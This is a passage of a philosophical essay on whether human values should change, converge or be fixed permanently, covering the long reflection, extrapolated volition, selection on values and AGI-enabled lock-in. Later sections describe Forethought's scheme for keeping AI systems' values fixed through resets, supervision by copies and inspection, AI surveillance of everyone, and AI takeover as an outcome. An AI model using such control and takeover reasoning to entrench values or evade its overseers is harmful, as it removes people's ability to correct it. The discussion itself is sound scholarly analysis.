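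A limit on editing one's own preferences has to be one that later selves will recognise. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game on a work night. Midnight is an easy limit to defend because it is a round number, but someone still playing at 12:01 who resolves to stop at 12:10 could just as easily choose 12:20. Most values have no such obvious stopping point. Gandhi can count pills that each do exactly 1 per cent of damage, but a person who wanted to be slightly less sentimental would have no way to measure the change. The clearest limit may be to allow no edits at all, but that would also rule out changes the original self would have welcomed.

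Edits can also weaken the fence. An oath restrains Gandhi only while he cares about keeping oaths, and the threat of losing his possessions works only while he wants them. If a different pill made him less attached to either, he might take a sixth murder pill without hesitating. A friend with power over him would be a better safeguard, provided the friend wasn't also taking pills. Over a million years, an institution would have to take the friend's place, and its values would have to last as well.

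Another commenter under *Mahatma Armstrong* suggests a more flexible limit for an AI system that works out what people would want if they were wiser and then acts on it. If the system could only adopt values that its user already finds acceptable, a committed racist would stay racist forever. The commenter would therefore let it move two or three steps away from the user's present values, and the user could change that limit later. This leaves room for improvement, but it brings back Alexander's problem, because a user whose values have already moved three steps may be happy to allow three more.

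### Greater intelligence without new preferences

People might want to become more intelligent without changing their preferences. Bostrom argues that this is possible in principle, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thinks a computer copy of a human brain might keep some of its human motivations even after being enhanced to superintelligence. But he warns that the enhancement process could easily corrupt those motivations, so preserving them may be hard in practice.

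The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that raising people's abilities far beyond the present human range, which he calls radical enhancement, would cut them off from what they value. This could happen even if no one edited their preferences. If two old friends love arguing about novels and one comes to think a thousand times faster than the other, she may value friendship and good books as much as ever. But she may find her friend's remarks predictable, and no existing novel may hold her attention.

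Bostrom holds that posthuman states, in which people have capacities far beyond those of any human today, could be good by present standards. People already value health, understanding and the enjoyment of music. A being with far more of all three would live well by those standards, even if nobody today could imagine its life. Small children can't imagine most of what makes adult life worthwhile, yet few adults wish they had remained six. Approval after a change is only weak evidence that the change was good, however.

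Bostrom is persuasive about general goods such as understanding, which a posthuman could have in abundance. Agar's worry is strongest for attachments to particular people and projects, because more of a general good can't replace them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a man who can take a pill that would give him new attachments and greater well-being. If he thinks honouring his present attachments matters more than the gain in well-being, the essay concludes that the pill would not be better for him and he should not take it. It predicts that most utilitarians will disagree. On this view, a posthuman life could be good by a person's present standards even if she has no reason to choose it.

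Enhancing intelligence first might also make it safer to edit preferences later, because a cleverer Gandhi would be better at seeing where a series of pills was leading. But people would still have to use the intelligence they have now to decide which enhancements to accept. A commenter under *Mahatma Armstrong* jokes about this problem in a story where he shows Armstrong's chain to an AI system as an example of what to avoid, and it asks him which step was the first mistake. He isn't smart enough to say, so he asks it to make him a little smarter. It agrees, and asks him for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

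## Would a long period of reflection bring values together or scatter them?

If people can't yet tell good changes from bad ones, they could postpone the irreversible ones and try to become wiser first. The long reflection is a proposal for humanity to do this, using a secure period to work out what is valuable. If people who began with different values all reached the same conclusions, humanity's starting values would matter less, and some value change beforehand might do little harm. If they ended up further apart, the future would still depend on whose values the reflection started with.

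### What the advocates propose

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests a period of reflection lasting centuries or more. In a 2019 research agenda, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years. The philosopher William MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces both remarks.

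MacAskill compares a long period of reflection to the time a young person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours of an 80-year life, and a million years is the same share as about a month.

Ord describes three phases for humanity. It first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and after that it sets about achieving its potential. MacAskill wants extinction risk reduced to essentially zero before the reflection starts. He also wants people to have far more intelligence and knowledge than they have now, and imagines perhaps ten billion of them debating what matters.

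During the reflection, MacAskill and Ord would put off anything that might settle the future by accident. MacAskill's main example is moving to other stars. Ord adds genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt very different bodies, so much of the self-modification that could speed up value change would have to wait. MacAskill would also have AI systems supply arguments for humans to judge, at least at first, rather than let people tell the systems to work out what is right and then do it.

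MacAskill wants a long period of reflection because thoughtful people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill expects that people today are making errors just as serious. In 2018 he hoped that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he said, he would be more inclined to doubt that a correct view exists.

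### Why people might agree in the end

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as the likely consequences of legalising euthanasia, and better evidence could settle the factual part. Others come from mistakes in reasoning. Someone may think it wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and also think that distance makes no moral difference. These three beliefs conflict, so he has to give one up. There may also be moral truths, in which case careful people could converge on them.

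*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI system that would predict the results of reflection so that nobody had to wait for them. Its simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky would extend this to humanity by asking what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The system would act on the wishes that agree.

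Yudkowsky names three possible problems with such a prediction. Spread means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, muddle means that they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. All three weaken the case for acting on the prediction, and they weaken the case for imposing something more than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

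This design requires much less than full agreement. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, if extrapolated people all object to being killed but differ about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. The page also compares moral opponents to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. But the scientists can settle their dispute by measuring an electron, and there may be no similar way to settle a dispute between two final values. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single unifying moral theory. He also said that different starting definitions of what to extrapolate might lead to different stable results or to nearly the same one.

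### Forethought's case against wide convergence

MacAskill later became more doubtful. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he co-wrote for Forethought, asks whether most people with power would come to the correct view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. If so, rough agreement is not enough, because two people who agree on nearly everything could each regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

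Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and freedom, but this may not mean that their values would converge, because these things are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, can support building a hospital, and so can someone who thinks a good life is one in which people get what they want. With advanced technology, they could pursue their final goals directly. The hedonist's ideal might then be a featureless bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other person would see little good in it.

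Some agreement also results from pressure. Under pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation in 1890, and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moreover, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could still be close together even if more reflection would move them far apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten yards, whichever way each went, but after 100 miles a one-degree difference in their headings would put them nearly two miles apart.

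Later generations' approval of a moral change is weak evidence that it was progress, so history doesn't clearly show that something keeps pulling people towards the truth. Forethought adds that even a real cause of past progress may not correct the moral errors that remain. Much of the progress against discrimination happened because the victims protested, organised and argued. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained however badly people used them.

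Better advice might help more. Superintelligent AI systems could correct false beliefs and bad logic, and might produce arguments that no human would think of. But people would still have to want the advice. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether they should have those aims. Similarly, someone might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that long ethical reflection would lead him to give the money to strangers.

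Great wealth could also make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much a person can enjoy spending on themselves. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. In the first case, there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. People may well come to believe them, but the truths could be very strange by human standards. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some will avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, they may accept the truths and ignore them, just as many already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

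If there are no such truths, and the right values for each person are those they would reach by reflecting in the way they prefer, then different people would have to reach the same values with nothing outside them as a guide. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, aiming to create as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. They would also need similar standards for reflecting, such as how much weight to give intuition against simplicity.

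Two people can be likely to agree on any given question and still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 50 independent questions, the chance that they agree on all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. In reality the chance would be higher, because the answers would not be independent, since one shared principle can settle many questions at once.

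The second half of the dilemma seems stronger than the first. Moral truth could plausibly strike people as alien, but they might also find it attractive once they understood it. Both halves rely on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. If a galaxy full of varied, happy and free people is nearly as good as any other, people could agree on that general description and let the details differ. Whether reflection makes values converge therefore depends on how abstractly we describe those values, and the same is true of convergence in history.

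Forethought considers convergence among humans alone less likely than either convergence that includes aliens and AI systems or no convergence even among humans, although people often assume that humans would converge only with each other. If nothing in the world pulls minds towards particular values, being human is too weak a similarity to make people agree on such a narrow target. If something does pull them, such as very strong arguments or the nature of pleasure itself, it should work on other minds too.

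### Trade between people who still disagree

People might get most of what they want without agreeing on values. Suppose most people want a familiar sort of utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, each would get nearly everything it cared about. Groups could also share resources by creating beings who have, for example, both the bliss that one group values and the wisdom that another does.

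Forethought finds this route more promising than general convergence, but it works badly between groups that each want as many resources as possible for a very specific use. Two sects that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Superintelligent advice and great wealth might make such open-ended wants more common. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population. So if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would start with about 1 per cent of the bargaining power among the people they would find it hardest to trade with.

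Threats could ruin the bargain. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky describes a related problem, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if talks fail, a random person gets to decide everything. Suppose also that 1 per cent of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as everyone else's heaven is good. With a value of 1 for heaven and 0 for nothing at all, failure is worth

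0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would do better with nothing at all, so they might give the 1 per cent nearly everything to avoid that lottery. Different rules for what happens when talks fail would prevent this, but the bargainers would have to adopt them first.

Weighing all this, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from less than 1 per cent. Most of the optimism in the essay comes from trade. But trade can only promote values that somebody still holds and has the resources to bargain for, so people who doubt convergence have a reason to keep many values alive until the bargaining starts.

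### Which idealised self should people believe?

The cases for convergence and trade both rest on the assumption that what a person would want after reflection should replace what they want now. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions this assumption by examining the theory that things are valuable to a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value them. He had treated the theory as roughly his best guess, but came to doubt that it gives people a standard they must obey.

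Joe Carlsmith says that to know everything relevant, he might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines that this "galaxy Joe" recommends a world of intricate light patterns bouncing between tiny mirrors. Asked whether the patterns are conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no, and the present Joe cannot understand what is good about them. The present Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. If there are no independent moral truths, nobody can check whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just developed alien values.

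Someone has to choose which kind of idealisation counts, and Carlsmith finds no neutral way to choose. Even with full information, people would still have to decide how to settle conflicts between the things they want. A person's present views about how to reflect may conflict with each other or be mistaken. Letting the idealised self choose the procedure is circular, because a procedure must already have been chosen to produce that self.

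More reflection does not remove the circularity. He considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, with each step checked by another ten, but then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. The long reflection has the same problem. Its proposed length ranges from centuries to a million years, and its advocates have not said what would show that it had gone on long enough.

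Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. His idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but he expects almost none of them to favour torturing cats or eating bricks, so their agreement can warn him against some mistakes. He treats them as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. This makes the present person's judgement final, however ignorant that person is. An eighteenth-century slaveholder could likewise reject an idealised self who had become an abolitionist.

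### When the order of the arguments matters

Carlsmith also worries that people could learn the same things in different orders and end up with different values. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose another novel turns people into altruists, and reading either one first makes a person immune to the other. Two friends who read both books in opposite orders would have the same information, but one would be an egoist and the other an altruist. Each would be glad to have read the books in the order they did.

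So approval at the end is a weak test of whether reflection went well. In Carlsmith's words, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Suppose that before a long reflection begins, people think it equally likely to improve their values or corrupt them. The final generation would approve of its own values 99 per cent of the time after an improvement and, say, 95 per cent of the time after a corruption. By Bayes' rule, its approval raises the chance that the values improved to

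0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent

which is hardly better than no test at all.

Repeating the reflection would be more informative. Several isolated groups could hear the arguments in different orders, and if they reached different conclusions, nobody should put much trust in any one group's approval of its own. This might eventually be practical, since Forethought expects that AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. Agreement between the groups would be encouraging but would not prove them right. Carlsmith, for example, raises the possibility that an idea could be so seductive that every version of him would succumb to it on the way to full information.

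One commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes changing in small steps, with each self approving the next. People could start with obvious improvements, such as removing the danger of extinction, and let their slightly wiser selves decide how to continue. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. But the commenter accepts that the obvious improvements soon run out and that even the early ones involve value judgements. Small approved steps can also lead to an outcome that the first self would reject, as in Armstrong's chain.

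### Could reflection itself cause value drift?

The long reflection could itself produce value drift, meaning change that the earlier holders would reject after informed reflection, because the people who finish it may not be the people who started it. With lives of 80 years, even 10,000 years is 125 lifetimes. Someone alive today might accept the conclusions she would reach after a thousand years of honest discussion with friends, without having to accept the conclusions of people born thousands of years later into a society devoted to debate.

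Those people would get their values from their upbringing and from each other as well as from arguments. Small losses would add up, as they do in repeated self-editing. If each lifetime replaced a random 1 per cent of people's values for reasons unrelated to argument, about 28 per cent of the original values would remain after 10,000 years. A commenter under Hanson's post on the long reflection fears that the ideas that spread best would come to dominate. In a society where people win respect by arguing well, those might be the ideas most fun to argue for.

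If one generation dropped a belief by mistake, a later one could find the old arguments in careful records and restore it. A terminal value is harder to recover this way, because people may have held it without any argument that would persuade someone who no longer cares about it. If moral truth exists and people can detect it, their values would keep returning to it. Otherwise, a longer reflection gives people more time to correct their factual mistakes, but also more time for their terminal values to change.

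### Hanson's objections and the replies

*Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that proponents of a long reflection underestimate how ordinary irreversible change is. Within a few decades, many people's small choices in the same direction can add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, people rebuilt the world's cities around cars without ever making one collective decision to do so. Preventing all such change for centuries would require far more government control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks that much control would deserve the name "world government".

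Ord hopes that minimal binding international rules would be enough for security, and he warns that a single world state could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. Hanson could agree about security and still say that such rules would not prevent irreversible change. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related objection that people can't first make the world safe and then keep their options open, because making it safe closes some options. A global authority strong enough to stop every dangerous experiment would already have decided much about how people live.

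Hanson also objects that people who grew up in a static world of discussion would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent it from ever ending. Stocker raises a similar worry in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he asks why people who had managed to cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, which is a fair point if people learn what they value partly by trying things.

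In the discussion under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse. A reply, apparently from Hanson, says that with enough effort, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. The rule would then forbid very little, though there may be a few other irreversible changes. For example, nobody could recall a fleet that had left for another galaxy at almost the speed of light, because the signal would take so long to catch up. A modest long reflection that delayed only a few such steps is much easier to defend. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

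Others in the discussion point out that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with hardly any technological change, and that many people dislike change. But early foragers didn't know how to develop new technology, and it would be much harder to hold back a technology that people understood and wanted. If a treatment could stop ageing, for example, one commenter thinks it unrealistic that governments could spend thousands of years forbidding people to live past 120 while philosophers decided whether living longer was wise.

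The most common defence of a long reflection is that the alternatives are worse, including extinction and severe value drift in an economy of computer copies of human brains, which Hanson described in his book *The Age of Em*. Someone who appears to be Hanson replies that he would prefer even an unregulated world of that kind to an eternal long reflection, and that it would contain more of what he values than today's world does. Better forecasts would therefore not settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about which futures are good.

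A commenter also notes that people will probably have dealt with the dangers of AI, one way or another, within a century or two, so a reflection lasting many centuries would come too late to help with them.

Even if the world agreed to a long period of reflection, it might find it hard to wait long enough. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that some country or company would break the agreement and lock in its own choices, the agreement would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 14,000. Institutions strong enough to achieve that would be very hard to overturn, even for people who had finished reflecting and wanted to act on what they had learned.

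## Will competition keep changing values, or can they be fixed permanently?

An agreement to put off irreversible choices is hard to keep partly because whoever breaks it may gain power over everyone else. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that competition, if it lasts long enough, will determine what everyone wants. Evolution favours creatures that leave more descendants than their rivals. Humans rarely think of descendants as their goal, but they have various poorly understood habits and desires that led their ancestors to have children. These work less well when conditions change. For example, the desire for sex produces fewer children once people have contraceptives. A creature that simply wanted descendants, and knew it, could work out how to have them in any conditions. Hanson therefore predicts that with enough further evolution, humanity's biological or artificial descendants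 will have this simple, conscious goal.

He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and he doesn't think a different government would prevent it. If a world democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at influencing it. Under a dictator, it would favour people who won his approval.

A value can disappear even if it only slightly reduces how many descendants its holders have. Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a bridge to help civilisation as a whole. Suppose 99 people in 100 are willing to do this, that they have 1 per cent fewer descendants in each generation as a result, and that children always take after their parents. After 1,000 generations, or about 30,000 years, fewer than one person in 200 would be willing. The calculation leaves out any benefits the builders might get in return, such as grateful neighbours,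 and assumes that people learn generosity only from their parents.

Hanson's prediction also doesn't follow from the arithmetic of selection alone. Selection acts on what creatures do, so a mother who loves her children and a mother who wants descendants in the abstract will do equally well if they raise equally large families. Hanson expects the abstract desire to prevail because it adapts better to new conditions. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much better. He adds that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also happens to serve other values, though he doubts that such an arrangement would last.

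In an essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom describes how competition might eliminate consciousness, play, love and art. In an economy of digital minds, unconscious programs might replace conscious ones by doing the same work more cheaply. The economy could then keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. Play, love and art might also disappear if they did not pay for themselves.

### Would selection favour patience?

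In 2013 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued, much more hopefully, that a being that plans ahead can compete to have descendants without wanting them for their own sake. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself both have to survive, gather resources and stop the other from taking everything. If they plan equally well, they will behave in much the same way for a long time, and selection will favour neither set of values.

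Christiano thinks this has not happened so far because animals, including humans, rarely plan over such long periods, and because people pass on their values badly. Children form their own values, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. If people could build machines that shared their values exactly, both problems would disappear. Selection would then favour patience, since patient people invest while others spend. If two groups both earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a fifth of its income on enjoyment, the second group will have half the wealth of the first after about 72 years.

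Hanson and Christiano therefore agree that competition pushes everyone towards the same behaviour, but disagree about whether it also changes what people ultimately want. One problem for Christiano is that patient people must eventually spend resources on the things they were waiting for. If they still have rivals then, spending will reduce their influence. His argument that their values will last therefore holds only if competition ends or weakens before they start to spend.

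It also protects few of the preferences people have now. Most of these are about people's own near future, and Christiano expects such preferences to die out.

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) divides Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes each one: that people who care most about the far future will have the most influence over it, that their values are on the whole only modestly worse than Christiano's by his own standards, and that a future shaped by people who share his values will be good.

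Against the claim about their values, Crawford points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics may also care intensely about the far future. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group's share grows whenever it spreads its values faster than average. Suppose patient people with good values start at 1 per cent and spread their values at a rate of 1.5, while people who care only about the near future have a rate of 1. Crawford then adds fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent and have a rate of 1.8. The equation gives these shares:

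| Steps | Patient people with good values, no fanatics | Patient people with good values, fanatics present | Fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 71% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Patience helps both groups against everyone else, but it gives people with good values no advantage over fanatics.

Fanatics may not keep such a lead, because most people find their ideas hard to accept in peaceful and prosperous times. Crawford replies that they recruit well in a crisis, when people are afraid and want a simple creed and a group to belong to. But he also describes a case that favours Christiano. A patient group with good values starts with 5 per cent of the population and grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. Ten fanatical groups share the other 95 per cent, and at each step a different one doubles while the other nine shrink to 0.8 of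 their size. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the patient one, yet after ten steps the patient group has more than 90 per cent of the population, because no single fanaticism stays popular for long.

Christiano could also say that fanatics in this model win by recruiting, and that recruiting would matter much less once people could fix their values and pass them on exactly. Crawford's objection is therefore strongest before then. But fanatics willing to use force would not need a large following to try to seize power during that period.

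Crawford also doubts that patient people will have the most influence. Those who care about the far future and share Christiano's values have good reasons to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they know how much is at stake, how hard consequences are to predict, and that they may be wrong about what is good. People with short-term goals have fewer such worries and can still change the far future by accident. Crawford cites Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

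Even if people with the right values controlled everything, they might build AI systems that did not share those values, or that faithfully shared values their makers would have rejected on reflection. Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident the future will be good, though he does not claim to show that it will be bad. His objections do not refute Christiano's main point that competition between good planners need not favour selfish values over generous ones.

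In 2014 Christiano made a related argument about wealth. If machines adopt their owners' values and most income comes from owning machines, then someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep 1 per cent as the world grows. Tomasik replies that some people will have invested in Google and others in Pets.com, a failed online shop. Christiano accepts this, and says his claim is only about the expected share. Over long periods, an owner's actual share can differ greatly from the expected one. If shares rose and fell at random until one owner had everything, someone who began with 1 per cent would have a 1 per cent chance of being that owner and would otherwise end up with nothing.

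Tomasik adds that the changes would not be random. Countries often band together against a power that looks likely to dominate them, and the poor sometimes take wealth from the rich. He thinks competing machines would probably form coalitions too.

### How a civilisation could make its values permanent

Hanson thinks the only way to escape selection is to stop evolution, and that this would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains how such a government could keep the same values for millions of years. Its explanation assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

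The government would need a much fuller record of its values than writing can provide. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, either a computer copy of a human brain or an artificial mind that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. When a new problem arose, officials could start up the stored mind and ask it to decide.

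Stored data decays, but an institution can repair it by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a single binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the end of a year. One copy would probably fail within a century. If the institution kept 21 copies and reset them all to the majority value every year, the chance of losing the digit in a million years would be about three in 100 billion. With 51 copies of each digit, it could store a mind of a million billion digits for a million years, almost certainly without losing a digit. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteorite could destroy them all.

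Error correction does not prevent a working mind from changing its values as it learns. Forethought suggests several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and inspect their internal workings for signs of doubt. For important decisions, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, tell them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them debate. This would help with Carlsmith's worry that the order in which people hear arguments can determine what they end up valuing.

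A fresh copy may still have to learn a great deal about a changed world before it can judge well, and that learning may change its values. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the problem by banning the arguments that caused trouble, or by stopping philosophy, technology and social change altogether. Forethought is especially confident that values could last for millions of years on Earth because a civilisation could preserve them by stopping such change. But anyone who values learning and discovery, as Yudkowsky does, would then lose much of what they wanted to preserve.

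The institution would also have to defend itself. AGI systems could run its army, factories and power stations, so it would not depend on people who might rebel. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces. But the price of computing power has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the slow end of that range, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years, and at the fast end to about $2 trillion after ten.

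Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

Natural disasters are a smaller danger. Ord estimates that they have about a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently ruining humanity this century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. A civilisation of machines should do much better, because the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust and starving plants of sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

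The failure of earlier attempts at permanence is therefore a poor guide to whether future ones would fail. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years because other countries defeated it, and a world government would have no other countries to fear. Other regimes changed when a leader died or the army changed sides, but neither would threaten a government whose officials were loyal machines with backups. Forethought is confident in its claims about storage and defence, but less sure that people can build AGI with the values they intend, or that those values would never drift.

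### Do the effects of present actions wash out?

A common objection to trying to improve future values is that the effects will eventually fade, whereas preventing extinction makes a permanent difference. MacAskill answers this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) by looking for effects that could easily have failed to happen, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

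MacAskill first questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of settling this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly determine who lives here, and the case for it depends on the replacements not being much better than humans. If they would be equally good, preventing extinction would still be worthwhile, but perhaps 75 per cent less valuable than it first seems. The case for preventing an AI takeover requires a stronger judgement. The AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, so longtermists have to believe that it would be worse than one under human control. MacAskill sees no strong reason why they could make that judgement but could not judge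 whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

MacAskill argues that past change does not show that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. Tomasik uses the similar image of a golf ball that rolls around a course until it falls into a hole and stays there. If a civilisation had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would almost certainly enter one within a million years.

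These comparisons assume that a state of fixed values is hard to leave. If a civilisation also had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of leaving it, its values would be fixed only about half the time, and they might be different values each time. To spend 99 per cent of its time with fixed values, it would need to reduce the yearly chance of leaving to about one in a million. Forethought's system of copies and supervisors matters because it might make the chance that low.

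Rulers would not have to build that machinery all at once. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages would last more than a million years. If every stage had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the government would have only about a 17 per cent chance of completing them all. If the chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, its chance of success would be about 81 per cent. Rulers would therefore have to keep getting better at holding power to reach escape velocity.

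MacAskill thinks that attempts to fix values permanently are fairly likely because so many rulers have tried to entrench themselves or their creeds. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Rulers with AGI might not need to spy on their citizens, since they could design new citizens who approved of them. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is his own judgement and depends on AGI arriving soon and transforming technology quickly.

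### Why values might drift anyway

Tomasik doubts that a civilisation would have goals definite enough to preserve. Forethought's argument works best for an institution with one constitution and one set of interpreters. Tomasik thinks future AI may instead resemble an ecosystem or an economy, in which many agents pursue their own ends and no single goal describes the whole system. The system's behaviour would depend on how the agents interacted, so fixing every agent's values would not necessarily fix what they did together. For example, two countries could each value peace for ever and still go to war because neither trusted the other.

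He also thinks the methods that produce the most capable AI may be the hardest to check. Designers can prove that a simple program will keep its goals, but a system that learns without limit may be too complicated for such a proof. If several AI systems competed, each would be under pressure to improve itself quickly, even if that risked changing its goals. A human supervisor might not help much. Voters already struggle to understand their own societies, and the supervisor would have to judge the decisions of a galaxy-wide network that knew far more than any person.

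These doubts are serious for a world of many competitors, but a single dominant institution could use slower and simpler systems because it would have no rival to outpace it. It could also outlaw interactions it could not predict. Tomasik accepts that a central government could enforce conformity more easily in a digital world than past governments did, because it could edit rebellious impulses out of an agent's code. He leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard but considers the question very unclear.

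In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson says that MacAskill mixes up two ways for values to stop changing. An immortal power might conquer the world and impose its values forever, or competition in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common. Only the conqueror would need AGI with fixed values. Hanson thinks such a conqueror could emerge only if one AI system suddenly became far more capable than everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely.

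Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Software does not age, but it "consistently rots". Error correction does not fully prevent this, because even perfectly copied old programs usually stop working when the machines and programs around them change. An institution that refused to change might have the same trouble in a changing universe. Even if it avoided rot, Hanson expects it to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years.

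The two later Forethought essays answer part of this. Both rely on AGI systems never having to die, which would remove the problem of finding loyal successors. Both also describe ways to check AI systems against their original values, which cities and nations have never had. MacAskill also describes ways values could become permanent without a sudden leap by one AI system. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police machines to obey it. Hanson's point about aliens limits how long any lock-in could last, but a billion years is a thousand times as long as the million years at issue here.

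### Whose values would become permanent?

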